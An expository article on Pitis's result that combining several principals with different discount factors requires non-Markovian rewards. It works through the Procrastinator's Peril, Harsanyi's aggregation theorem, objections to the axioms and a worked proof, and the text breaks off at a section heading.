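# Why consistent multi-principal aggregation in reinforcement learning needs non-Markovian reward

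## How adding up two principals' values can produce endless postponement

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns from numerical rewards how to choose a sequence of actions. The usual methods assume one reward function and one rate at which future rewards lose value. But many agents serve more than one person or goal, which may differ on what is worth having and how long it is worth waiting for. The designers then have to merge the objectives into one, and the obvious way is to add them up, perhaps with weights. Silviu Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proved that this cannot work in general when the objectives discount the future at different rates. No ordinary reward function can then merge them and meet two modest requirements: the agent must keep to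 its own rankings as time passes, and it must treat two options as equal whenever everyone it serves does.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step, the world is in some *state* and the agent picks an *action*. The agent then receives a number, the *reward*, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. For the manager of a fishery, the state is the stock of fish in the bay, the action is this year's quota, and the reward is the profit on the catch. Next year's stock depends on this year's stock, the quota, and chance.

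A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards, and the usual choice is the expected discounted return. For a policy $\pi$ that starts in state $s$ it is

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \dots \mid s_0 = s\right].$$

Here $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by $\gamma$, so a higher factor means more patience. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, explain $\gamma$ as the probability that the process continues after each step rather than stopping. Under this interpretation, an agent looks ahead about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or two steps when $\gamma$ is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9.

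In an ordinary MDP with an endless future, a policy gains nothing by counting the years or consulting every quota the manager ever set. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) restate the classical result in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*: at least one policy that uses no randomness and looks only at the current state achieves the highest value from every state at once. Such a policy is called a *stationary policy* because it takes the same action in the same state at every date.

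The reason is simple, and the trouble with several objectives starts exactly where it fails. Suppose that after ten years the bay holds the same stock as at the start. The manager has the same quotas to choose from, the same odds, the same profits and just as endless a future. Counted from year zero, every reward still to come carries an extra factor of $\gamma^{10}$, but that factor multiplies all the options alike, and a common positive factor never changes which option is largest. So the quota that was best in year zero is best in year ten. The equation that the best values satisfy, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, contains no date at all:

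$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s')\right] \right\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state. (A fixed end date would spoil this. A manager in the last year before the bay closes for good may as well catch everything, and Gazi and colleagues note that with a fixed number of steps the best policy generally does depend on the date.) The argument needs one common factor. Two objectives with different discount factors do not have one.

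### Principals, and what they can ask of a combined objective

A *principal* is a person, group or objective on whose behalf the agent acts, with its own reward function and discount factor. The fishery might have two principals, a boat owner whose loan falls due at Christmas and a village council that thinks about the next generation. One person's wishes for comfort and for a pension can also count as two principals.

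A reward is *Markovian* if it depends only on the current state and action. Profit on this year's catch, given this year's stock, is Markovian. A bonus for catching more than last year is non-Markovian because it also depends on last year's catch, which can't be determined from the current stock. The *history* is the sequence of states and actions up to the present step. For the manager, it is the logbook of stocks and quotas.

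An agent has *time consistency* if it will rank tomorrow's options tomorrow the same way it ranks them today. If a time-consistent manager judges this year that closing the bay next year is better than opening it, and nothing surprising happens in between, the manager will still think so next year. An agent without time consistency makes plans that it later overturns.

The last idea comes from welfare economics and is named after Vilfredo Pareto. The weak form used here, *Pareto indifference*, requires the combined objective to rank two options equally whenever every principal is indifferent between them. If neither the boat owner nor the council cares whether the bay closes in March or April, the manager should not care either. The condition does not settle cases where the principals disagree, and few people object to it.

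### The Procrastinator's Peril

Pitis opens the argument with an example called the Procrastinator's Peril. It has one state, so nothing the agent does now changes what it can do later. At each step the agent either plays or works. One objective gives a reward of 0.5 for each step of play and nothing for work, with a discount factor of 0.5. The other gives a reward of 0.3 for each step of work and nothing for play, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted returns with equal weights and picks the plan with the highest total.

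Consider the plan of playing $k$ times and then working forever. The play objective collects

$$0.5 + 0.5(0.5) + \dots + 0.5(0.5^{k-1}) = 1 - 0.5^k.$$

Working forever from today is worth $0.3/(1-0.9) = 3$ to the work objective, and a delay of $k$ steps multiplies that by $0.9^k$. The total is therefore

$$(1 - 0.5^k) + 3(0.9^k).$$

| Steps of play before work begins | Play objective | Work objective | Sum |
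|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 2.19 | 3.06 |
| never work | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Playing once and then working forever gives the largest sum of any plan, including those that mix play and work in some other order, because it takes the larger reward at every step. At the first step, play adds 0.5 to the sum and work adds 0.3. At the second, play adds 0.25 and work adds 0.27. Work stays ahead at every later step because the play reward halves with each step of delay, while the work reward loses only a tenth.

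The agent plays once, as planned. A step later it is back in the only state and adds up the two returns again. The sum has not changed, because a Markovian reward and two fixed weights don't account for the step already spent playing. Play still adds 0.5 and work 0.3, so the best plan in the table is again to play once and then work forever, and the agent plays. The same thing happens at every later step. The agent always plans to start work at the next step, so it never starts.

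The agent actually follows the bottom row, which is worth 1.00 by the sum it was trying to maximise. That is less than a third of the value of the plan it adopted at the start, and no plan that begins with play is worth less. If it had simply worked and never tried to balance the objectives, it would have received 3.00.

At the first step, the agent ranks "work from step two on" above "play at step two, then work" (3.20 against 3.18). At the second step, it reverses that ranking (3.00 against 3.20), which violates time consistency. Neither objective causes the reversal alone, because each has a single discount factor and the passage of a step rescales all its options equally. An agent with only the play objective would always play, and one with only the work objective would always work. To stay consistent, an agent that sums the two would have to multiply the play part by 0.5 and the work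 part by 0.9 with each step that passes. Recomputing the sum from scratch instead restores both parts to full size, which increases the weight of play relative to work every time.

*Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, a LessWrong post about a person with a long-term and a short-term reward, traces the person's inconsistency to the same reset. The post points out that with a single discount rate, the reset would only scale the whole reward function and wouldn't change decisions.

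Changing the weights does not fix the problem. Suppose the play objective's value is multiplied by some weight $w$ and the work objective's is left alone. Play is the better first step when $0.5w > 0.3$, or $w > 0.6$. Judged from the start, though, play at step $t$ is worth $0.5w(0.5^t)$ and work is worth $0.3(0.9^t)$. The value of play shrinks faster, so work eventually becomes the better choice, however large $w$ is. For every weight above 0.6, the agent therefore always plans to start work later and never does. With $w = 2$, it plans at every step to play three more times and then start work. For weights below 0.6, it works from the first step, and the play objective has no effect on its behavior.

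Foresight does not help much either. Suppose the agent foresees that it will play at every later step, whatever it does now. Working once and then playing forever is worth 0.80, and playing forever is worth 1.00, so it plays. To stop postponing work, it would need to commit to a plan at the start or remember at the second step that it has already played.

### Two people with different patience

The arithmetic is the same when the two objectives belong to different people. For example, a household robot might add the play reward of a tenant who is leaving soon to the work reward of the owner, who wants the roof mended. Each day the robot amuses the tenant and plans to start on the roof the next day, so it never starts.

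In that story the two people want different things. They do not have to. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, describe two owners of a hotel, Alice and Bob, who receive identical payments and differ only in patience, with discount factors of 2/3 and 1/3. Left as it is, the hotel earns each of them 3 million dollars a year. They can expand it once, at a cost of 1 million each in that year, and earn 6 million each a year from then on. Alice alone would expand at once (11 million in discounted value, against 9 for never expanding). Bob alone would never expand (4.5 million, against 2 for expanding at once). The sum of their values is highest when the hotel waits exactly two years:

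| Years before expansion | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Bahmani and colleagues look for the plan that is best as judged at the start, and they conclude that an agent must keep count of the years to carry it out. An agent that keeps no count and adds up the values anew each January gets the same table every time. It therefore always decides to wait two more years, and the hotel never expands. Bob is content with that, but Alice is worse off and the summed value is lower.

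Economists knew of this difficulty long before anyone posed it for reinforcement learning. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, trace it to papers by Marglin and Feldstein in the 1960s and give a simple example. Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience one of 0.8. They share everything and choose by adding their values. Offered 10 units of enjoyment today or 15 tomorrow, they take the 10, since 10 + 10 = 20 beats 15(0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5. Offered the same choice one day further off, they prefer to wait, since 15(0.5² + 0.8²) = 13.35 beats 10(0.5 + 0.8) = 13. But when that day comes, they add again, get 20 against 19.5, and take the 10. On their own, Constantine would always take the 10 and Patience would always wait.

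Jackson and Yariv offer indirect evidence that real principals such as spouses differ in patience. Wives tend to be younger than their husbands and to live longer, and an analysis of Canadian data that they cite suggests that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect about 50% more remaining years than he can. Spouses' horizons therefore tend to differ, and it is natural, though not certain, to infer that their discount factors do too. Jackson and Yariv also ran laboratory experiments in which one subject chose payment streams for others with different discount factors. Three quarters of these planners were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2% chose consistently over time.

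### The theorem

The Procrastinator's Peril suggests that replacing the plain sum with a cleverer Markovian reward would not solve the problem. Any Markovian reward assigns fixed values to playing and working, and the best policy for it is stationary. With a single state, that means playing forever or working forever, unless the two tie, in which case the agent has no reason to prefer any plan to another. No Markovian reward ranks "play once, then work" strictly above every other plan. A designer can reward only work, which makes the agent perfectly consistent but ignores one of the two principals.

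Pitis's theorem generalizes this point to several principals who each have a Markovian reward but whose discount factors differ. If their combined preference satisfies time consistency, Pareto indifference and the usual axioms of rational choice under risk, and gives some weight to principals who discount differently, then a Markovian reward cannot in general represent it. This holds even if the combined discount factor can vary with the current state and action. When all the principals share one discount factor, a weighted sum of their rewards is enough. "Markovian" here refers to the states in which the principals' own rewards are written. As Gazi and colleagues remark, defining the state as the entire history makes any process Markovian, but that state may be unmanageably large.

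Pitis, Bailey and Ba (2022) presented a first version of the result, *Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations*, at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and linked it to procrastination in humans. A second version, *Multi-Objective Agency Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, followed at a workshop of the ICML conference in 2023. The full paper, with Pitis as sole author, appeared in the main track of NeurIPS later that year. It presents both the impossibility result and a fix that requires one extra parameter per objective.

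The closest result to Pitis's in economics is an earlier theorem by Jackson and Yariv (2015). They proved that if people differ at all in how they discount the future, every way of combining their utility functions that respects unanimous preferences and does not simply follow one person must be time-inconsistent. Their theorem concerns people who choose a common stream of consumption, with no states for actions to change. Pitis works with Markov decision processes and asks what kind of reward function a designer must give an agent for it to serve such people consistently.

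## How the axioms turn preferences into values and weights

In the Procrastinator's Peril, the agent adds two discounted returns. A designer could combine them differently, for example by multiplying them or always helping whichever principal is doing worse. Pitis derives the addition from the weaker assumptions that the principals and the agent can rank possible futures and that their rankings meet a few conditions, or *axioms*. Rewards, discount factors and weighted sums all follow from these assumptions.

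### What the preferences rank

A *prospect* $(s,\Pi)$ is a starting state $s$ together with a policy $\Pi$ for everything that comes after it. The capital letter marks a policy that may depend on history, such as "play once, then work forever", which no stationary policy can produce. For the manager of the fishery, one prospect is "a bay with 500 tonnes of fish, and a yearly quota of 50 tonnes until the stock falls below 400". Chance affects the stock, so a prospect covers many possible futures, each with its own probability.

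*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) explains the problems with ranking futures alone or policies alone. Suppose a manager sets a reckless quota and the stock happens to survive. Someone who has only the record of what happened must decide whether to judge the good result or the risk. To judge the risk, they would need to know what the manager would have done if the stock had collapsed, and the record doesn't contain that. Ranking policies without a starting state is also a problem, because the same quota rule may be excellent in a full bay and disastrous in a depleted one.

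Preferences must also cover *lotteries* over prospects, such as a 30% chance of one and a 70% chance of another, because taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to a probability distribution over next states, written $T(s,a)$. A working agent only chooses between prospects that start in its current state, so to compare a full bay with a depleted one, Pitis imagines a designer who chooses behind a "veil of ignorance", before knowing which state the agent will start in. This assumes that preferences ignore how the agent reached a state.

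### Four conditions and a number for every prospect

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, gave the standard conditions for rational choice under risk. For any lotteries $p$, $q$ and $r$, with $\succ$ for "is strictly preferred to":

- **Asymmetry.** If $p \succ q$, then not $q \succ p$.
- **Negative transitivity.** If $p$ is not better than $q$, and $q$ is not better than $r$, then $p$ is not better than $r$.
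- **Independence.** If $p \succ q$, then $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \succ \alpha q + (1-\alpha) r$ for every probability $\alpha$ above 0. Mixing the same chance of $r$ into both options does not change which is better.
- **Continuity.** If $p \succ q \succ r$, then some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is better than $q$, and some other mixture of them is worse.

Asymmetry and negative transitivity together mean that the preferences form a single ranking, with ties allowed. Preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some function $V$ gives each prospect a number such that one lottery is preferred to another exactly when its expected $V$ is higher.

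*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) shows how probabilities produce these numbers. A thriving bay gets the value 1 and a collapsed one gets 0. If the village council is indifferent between closing the bay for five years and a lottery with an 80% chance of a thriving bay and a 20% chance of collapse, then closure has the value 0.8. Continuity guarantees that some probability makes the council indifferent. Independence lets us replace closure with its equivalent lottery inside any larger lottery, so the value of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the values in it.

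The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as with temperature scales. Another choice gives $a + bV$ with $b$ positive, which represents the same preferences. By the theorem, any two functions whose expected values represent the same preferences differ only by a positive factor and a constant.

### Where the reward and the discount factor come from

Time consistency connects the preferences at one step with those at the next. Write $a\Pi$ for "take action $a$ now, then follow $\Pi$". The axiom is

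$$(s,a\Pi) \succ (s,a\Omega) \quad\text{if and only if}\quad (T(s,a),\Pi) \succ (T(s,a),\Omega).$$

The axiom compares the manager's rankings of later plans just before and just after setting this year's quota. It does not cover how the manager ranks those plans after seeing how many fish survived.

Now fix the state and the action, and let only the later policy vary. There are two ways to score a later policy $\Pi$. One is the value today of the whole plan, $V(s,a\Pi)$, and the other is the expected value from the next state on, $V(T(s,a),\Pi)$. By time consistency, the two scores rank all later policies in the same order, including random mixtures of them. Both are also expected-value representations, so they can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. Call the constant $R(s,a)$ and the factor $\gamma(s,a)$:

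$$V(s,a\Pi) = R(s,a) + \gamma(s,a)\,V(T(s,a),\Pi).$$

This is a generalized Bellman equation, derived without assuming a reward or a discount factor. These are the two numbers that convert tomorrow's scale of value into today's.

The argument treats each state and action separately, so the discount factor need not be the same everywhere. Pitis gives an example of why it may need to vary. An agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and it can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. Staying on the low path forever is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. Pitis also assigns values to some routes that change paths, and shows that no single discount factor fits all the values. With a factor of 0.9, rewards that fit the values of the best routes make the high path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order.

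The middle and high paths need different discount factors to produce these values. Suppose that an agent on the middle path gets 80 if it jumps at once and 70 if it walks one more step first. With a factor of 0.9, the reward for that step must be 70 − 0.9(80) = −2, so walking there forever is worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20 instead of 0. A reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875 would fit both facts, since 0.875(80) = 70. On the high path, suppose the best route is worth 70, or 60 after one more step. A factor of 0.9 then makes staying forever worth −30, while the correct value of 50 requires a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5.

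The factor can exceed 1 for some steps. Pitis requires only that policy changes stop mattering if they happen far enough in the future. Earlier derivations by the economists Meyer and Epstein capped the factor at 1 by considering an agent that repeats the same step forever. Pitis replies that some steps can't be repeated, so there is no need for preferences about repeating them. For example, a chess player can't open with the same pawn move again and again.

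A fixed discount factor is still enough to find the best policy for one rational agent. Given any factor below 1, Pitis constructs a reward for which the same policy is best and has the same value. But this reward can rank worse policies in the wrong order, as in the cliff example, which matters if the agent never finds the best policy.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, reach almost the same equation from preferences over lotteries of finite histories. They point out that the four conditions already guarantee a reward, since each step can be rewarded by the amount it adds to the value of the history so far, but this reward may depend on the whole history. To get a Markovian reward, they add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, under which putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference between their values by a factor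 that depends only on that step. They prove that a Markovian reward can represent the preferences if and only if all five axioms hold.

Their factor lies between 0 and 1. They show that without the upper limit, the fifth axiom is equivalent to requiring that adding the same first step to two histories never changes which is better, which is close to time consistency. The larger disagreement is over what to rank. Pitis objects to preferences over histories because people often consider what might have happened when they judge what did happen. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, note that Bowling and colleagues' result also depends on how they compare policies. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as better than another if its histories are better from some length onward, which Abel and Ho call natural but only one of several options.

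### Harsanyi's theorem

Now suppose there are several principals, each with preferences that meet the four conditions and a value function $V_i$. The agent's combined preferences meet the four conditions too, with a value function $V_\Sigma$, and they satisfy Pareto indifference. The economist John Harsanyi stated in 1955 that the combined value must then be a constant plus a weighted sum of the principals' values:

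$$V_\Sigma(p) = c + \sum_i w_i V_i(p).$$

The number $w_i$ is the *aggregation weight* of principal $i$. The theorem does not use time consistency.

Two principals are enough to see why it holds. Suppose the boat owner and the council value four plans as follows:

| Plan | Boat owner | Village council |
|---|---|---|
| Close the bay | 0 | 0 |
| Fish in spring | 4 | 0 |
| Protect the spawning ground | 0 | 6 |
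| Fish and protect | 4 | 6 |

Consider a coin toss between "fish and protect" and "close the bay". It is worth 2 to the owner and 3 to the council. A coin toss between "fish in spring" and "protect the spawning ground" is also worth 2 and 3. Both principals are indifferent between the tosses, so the agent must be too:

$$\tfrac12 V_\Sigma(\text{both}) + \tfrac12 V_\Sigma(\text{close}) = \tfrac12 V_\Sigma(\text{fish}) + \tfrac12 V_\Sigma(\text{protect}).$$

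If the agent's scale gives closure the value 0, then the value of doing both is the value of fishing plus the value of protecting. A similar comparison gives the weights. The owner and the council are each indifferent between a plan worth 1 to the owner and 0 to the council and a one-in-four chance of fishing in spring, with closure otherwise. The plan's combined value is therefore a quarter of $V_\Sigma(\text{fish})$, which is the owner's weight. The council's weight is a sixth of $V_\Sigma(\text{protect})$.

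Multiplying the principals' values fails this test. The product is 24 for "fish and protect" and 0 for every other plan, so the first coin toss would be worth 12 and the second 0, although neither principal cares which toss takes place.

The example needs plans that help one principal without affecting the other, but the theorem does not. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, and others have since given new proofs. *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) gives a short one for a finite number of outcomes. It treats each value function as a vector with one entry per outcome. If $V_\Sigma$ were not a constant plus a weighted sum of the $V_i$, part of it would be at right angles to every $V_i$ and to the constant vector. Suppose we start from a lottery in which every outcome is equally likely and shift the probabilities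 slightly in the direction of that part. The probabilities still add up to 1 and no principal's expected value changes, but the agent's does, which violates Pareto indifference.

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that combined preferences that nearly satisfy Pareto indifference are still close to a weighted sum.

The theorem gives one set of weights for all prospects, so the same weights apply in every state and under every policy. The manager can't give the council a weight of 1 when the bay is full and 3 when it is depleted. The council may still have more influence over decisions in a depleted bay if it has more at stake there, but that difference belongs in the council's values.

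### What the weights can be

Pareto indifference allows negative weights. Hänni points out that an agent maximising *minus* the sum of everyone's values satisfies it, because the agent is indifferent whenever all the principals are. Pitis chose this weak condition on purpose, because if everyone except a sociopath is indifferent between two options, the agent may reasonably prefer the one the sociopath dislikes.

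Stronger conditions exclude this, and Mongin (1994) sets out two of them in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. If the agent must find $p$ at least as good as $q$ whenever every principal does, no weight can be negative. If the agent must also strictly prefer $p$ whenever, in addition, at least one principal strictly prefers it, every weight must be positive. This second condition, *strong Pareto*, implies Pareto indifference, so any impossibility proved with Pareto indifference also holds under strong Pareto.

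The weights are not always unique. Suppose the boat owner's bank is a third principal and ranks everything as the owner does. We can then shift weight from one to the other without changing any decision. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, give a condition that prevents this: for each principal, there must be two lotteries that everyone else ranks equally but that principal does not.

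The theorem also doesn't determine which weights are fair. Doubling all of the owner's values leaves the owner's preferences unchanged but halves the owner's weight. "Equal weights" is therefore meaningful only if the principals' values are on a common scale, which the four conditions don't provide. The economist Amartya Sen also objected that the weights could depend on the preferences being combined, in which case the theorem would not give a general rule for adding up welfare. Mongin answers with a version in which the same weights apply to every possible set of utility functions. This version also assumes that the ranking of two options depends only on how much utility each person gets from those two.

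Pitis adds two technical conditions. *Unrestricted domain* requires the method of combination to work for every set of principals whose preferences satisfy the axioms, which excludes methods that work only when the principals share a discount factor. *Sensitivity* requires that, for each principal, some change in that principal's preferences changes the combined preferences when the others' are held fixed. It is meant to rule out weights of zero. Without it, the agent could achieve consistency by following only the boat owner's preferences, since a single principal's preferences are already consistent.

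Read literally, sensitivity is slightly too weak to produce a contradiction. An agent could add up everyone's values when all the discount factors agree and obey only the owner when they differ. Each principal would still make a difference in some cases, so the condition would hold, but the council would have zero weight whenever its discount factor differed from the owner's. The contradiction therefore also requires assuming that principals keep non-zero weights when their discount factors differ, which is reasonable for an agent that is supposed to serve them all.

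### Objections to the axioms

Independence is the most disputed of the four conditions. It rules out the common approach of maximising one objective while keeping another from falling below a minimum. Bowling and colleagues give a small example that also works for the fishery. Suppose the manager maximises the owner's expected value, provided that the council's is not negative. Plan B gives the owner 1 and the council −1. Plan A has an even chance of that result or of 0 for the owner and 1 for the council, so its expected values are 0.5 and 0. The manager chooses A because B falls below the council's minimum.

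Now suppose a coin toss comes first. If it lands heads, the owner gets 0 and the council gets 1, whichever plan the manager chose. If it lands tails, the chosen plan goes ahead. Choosing A is then worth 0.25 to the owner and 0.5 to the council, and choosing B is worth 0.5 to the owner and 0 to the council. Both choices meet the minimum, so the manager prefers B. Adding the same chance of the same result to both plans has reversed the manager's ranking.

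One could defend the manager by giving up independence, but if the coin lands tails, B again falls below the minimum and the manager switches from B to A. Bowling and colleagues say that one may reject independence, but it is much harder to accept that the best way to continue a history changes once that history becomes certain. The manager could stick with B by taking into account that the coin might have landed heads, but the choice would then depend on something that never happened.

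Another objection to independence, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk trace to the economist Peter Diamond, concerns fairness. Suppose two crews have equal claims to one fishing licence, and giving it to either crew is equally good. The axioms imply that tossing a coin for the licence is no better than handing it to one of them, yet many people think the toss is fairer. A common reply is that fair treatment is part of the outcome, so winning the licence in a toss and being handed it are different outcomes. That reply is sound, but the state must then record how the crew got the licence.

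Critics also object to continuity because it excludes absolute priorities. For example, a council might refuse any risk of collapse, however small, for any gain in profit. Bowling and colleagues note that a theory without continuity can represent such preferences, but with several numbers instead of one.

Some critics accept the four conditions but reject Pareto indifference for risky options. In the fishery example, the first coin toss gives something to both principals or to neither, while the second always gives something to only one of them. Someone who cares about equal results might prefer the first toss, although each principal is indifferent between the two. But by continuity, an agent with this preference would still choose the first toss if its chance of the good result fell slightly below one half. Both principals would then prefer the second toss, because it would leave them better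 off in expectation.

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Suppose the owner is sure the cod will return and the council is sure they won't. Both would welcome a deal that gives the owner the whole bay if the cod return and the council the whole bay if they don't, but one of them is wrong. Pitis acknowledges that the theorem fails when principals judge prospects by different probabilities, as Desai, Critch and Russell pointed out in 2018. Pitis proposes that the agent work out what each principal would want given the agent's own probabilities, arguing that an agent that knows more than its principals gets worse results if it lets them bet against each other on mistaken beliefs. But the agent then acts on preferences that the principals may not recognise as theirs.

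A similar correction for time would remove the impossibility. If there were an "objective" rate of time preference, the agent could use it in place of each principal's own discount factor, and a weighted sum of rewards would be enough. Pitis raises this possibility but leaves it open. The parallel with probabilities seems weak. A forecast about cod can be checked against next spring's catch, but it is hard to see what evidence could show that a person is too impatient. Part of a discount factor may be factual, if it reflects the chance that a process will continue. Even then, people who agree on the facts need not have equal discount factors. A tenant who is leaving next month and an owner who is staying can agree on those facts and still have good reason to value next year's dry roof differently.

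## The proof that no Markovian reward will do

Each principal's preferences come with a discount factor for every state and action, and Pareto indifference fixes one set of weights for all prospects. Pitis proves in Theorem 4 of the 2023 paper that an agent cannot in general respect both the discount factors and the weights. The theorem assumes three distinct policies, $\Pi$, $\Omega$ and $\Lambda$, none of which is a mixture of the other two, and principals who may have any preferences over prospects that satisfy the four conditions for choice under risk and time consistency. Under these assumptions, no combined preference over prospects satisfies those same conditions and also Pareto indifference, unrestricted domain and sensitivity.

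The theorem is about preferences and does not mention rewards, but the conclusion about rewards follows quickly. Suppose a designer writes down a Markovian reward and a positive discount factor $\gamma(s,a)$ for each state and action. Two plans that begin with the same action then differ in value by

$$V(s,a\Pi) - V(s,a\Omega) = \gamma(s,a)\left[V(T(s,a),\Pi) - V(T(s,a),\Omega)\right].$$

Multiplying by a positive factor never changes a sign, so the agent ranks the two plans the same way before and after the action. The agent's values are expected values, so the four conditions hold too. (Pitis pointed this out in 2019 for ordinary MDPs with a fixed discount factor.) Any Markovian reward therefore gives the agent the kind of preference that, by the theorem, cannot also respect all the principals.

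### One difference, expanded in two orders

Fix a state $s$ and an action $a$, and write $V_i(\Pi)$ for $V_i(T(s,a),\Pi)$, the value that principal $i$ assigns to following policy $\Pi$ from the next step on. Since the method of combination must work for every set of principals, we can choose principal 1 to rank three policies $\Pi$, $\Lambda$, $\Omega$ from best to worst, and principal 2 to rank them in the opposite order. Adding a constant to a principal's values changes no preference, so we can set $V_1(\Lambda) = V_2(\Lambda) = 0$.

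Now let $\Pi_\beta$ be the mixture that follows $\Pi$ with probability $\beta$ and $\Omega$ otherwise. Its value to each principal is the average

$$V_i(\Pi_\beta) = \beta V_i(\Pi) + (1-\beta)V_i(\Omega).$$

For principal 1, this rises from below zero to above zero as $\beta$ goes from 0 to 1, so principal 1 is indifferent between the mixture and $\Lambda$ at some probability $\beta_1$. Principal 2 is indifferent at some $\beta_2$. The proof picks principals for whom $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ differ.

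The quantity to watch is how much better $\Pi_\beta$ is than $\Lambda$ for the agent, judged today, when both plans begin with action $a$. Harsanyi's theorem splits today's combined value into the principals' values, and the Bellman equation then carries each principal's value forward one step with that principal's own discount factor. The rewards for the first step are the same in both plans and cancel:

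$$V_\Sigma(s,a\Pi_\beta) - V_\Sigma(s,a\Lambda) = w_1\gamma_1 V_1(\Pi_\beta) + w_2\gamma_2 V_2(\Pi_\beta).$$

We can also do this in the other order. The agent's preferences are time-consistent, so they have a Bellman equation of their own, with an aggregate discount factor $\gamma_\Sigma$. Applying it first, and Harsanyi's theorem to what remains, gives

$$V_\Sigma(s,a\Pi_\beta) - V_\Sigma(s,a\Lambda) = \gamma_\Sigma\left[w_1 V_1(\Pi_\beta) + w_2 V_2(\Pi_\beta)\right].$$

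All three discount factors here belong to the same state and action. The two right-hand sides must be equal for every $\beta$. At $\beta = \beta_1$ the terms for principal 1 vanish, which leaves

$$w_2\gamma_2 V_2(\Pi_{\beta_1}) = w_2\gamma_\Sigma V_2(\Pi_{\beta_1}).$$

Neither $w_2$ nor $V_2(\Pi_{\beta_1})$ is zero, so $\gamma_\Sigma = \gamma_2$. At $\beta = \beta_2$, the terms for principal 2 vanish, and the same reasoning gives $\gamma_\Sigma = \gamma_1$. So the two principals must have the same discount factor, but the method is required to work for principals whose discount factors differ. In a larger group, we can let everyone else be indifferent among all plans, so their terms drop out.

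The condition on the three policies keeps $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ distinct. If $\Lambda$ were an equal mixture of $\Pi$ and $\Omega$, for example, both principals would be indifferent at $\beta = 0.5$, and substituting that value would only give $0 = 0$. A single state and two actions are enough to meet the condition, using the policies "always play", "always work" and "play once, then work".

Rescaling a principal's values between today and tomorrow doesn't avoid the problem, because the four conditions fix each principal's values for all prospects at once, up to one positive factor and one constant. Replacing $V_i$ by $a + bV_i$ changes the reward in the Bellman equation but not the discount factor $\gamma_i$, which is part of the principal's preferences.

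The proof also uses the same weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ for prospects that start today and those that start tomorrow. Harsanyi's theorem allows this only because the combined preference ranks all prospects together, regardless of how the agent reached a state.

### The same argument with numbers

Suppose the fishery manager is about to set this year's quota and is comparing three plans for the years after it: free fishing ($\Pi$), closing the bay ($\Omega$) and keeping the present quota ($\Lambda$). Judged from next year on, they are worth 1, −1 and 0 to the boat owner and −1, 3 and 0 to the village council. Both weights are 1. The discount factor for this step is 0.5 for the owner and 0.9 for the council.

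The mixture is a lottery that gives free fishing with probability $\beta$ and closure with probability $1-\beta$. It is worth $2\beta - 1$ to the owner and $3 - 4\beta$ to the council. The table compares this lottery with keeping the present quota. The last column divides the sum judged this year by the sum judged next year, which gives the aggregate discount factor needed for that row.

| Chance of free fishing | Owner, next year | Council, next year | Sum judged next year | Sum judged this year | Factor required |
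|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.14 | −0.7 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.4 | none |

At a chance of 0.5 the owner is indifferent, so the difference comes entirely from the council's values and shrinks at the council's rate. At 0.75 the council is indifferent, so the difference shrinks at the owner's rate. The manager therefore needs a factor of 0.9 for one lottery and 0.5 for the other, in the same bay and after the same quota. Changing the weights would not help, because only one principal's value contributes to the difference in each of these rows, and its weight multiplies both sums.

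In those two rows the manager ranks the options the same way in both years, and only the size of the difference fails to fit. At a chance of 0.9 the ranking changes. This year the manager computes 0.5(0.8) + 0.9(−0.6) = −0.14 and prefers to keep the quota. Next year the sum is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and the manager prefers the lottery, although nothing has changed except the year. The same reversal occurs for every chance of free fishing between about 0.85 and 1. Next year the owner's gain is larger than the council's loss, but this year the owner's impatience halves the gain, while the loss shrinks by only a tenth.

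### Why a variable discount factor does not help

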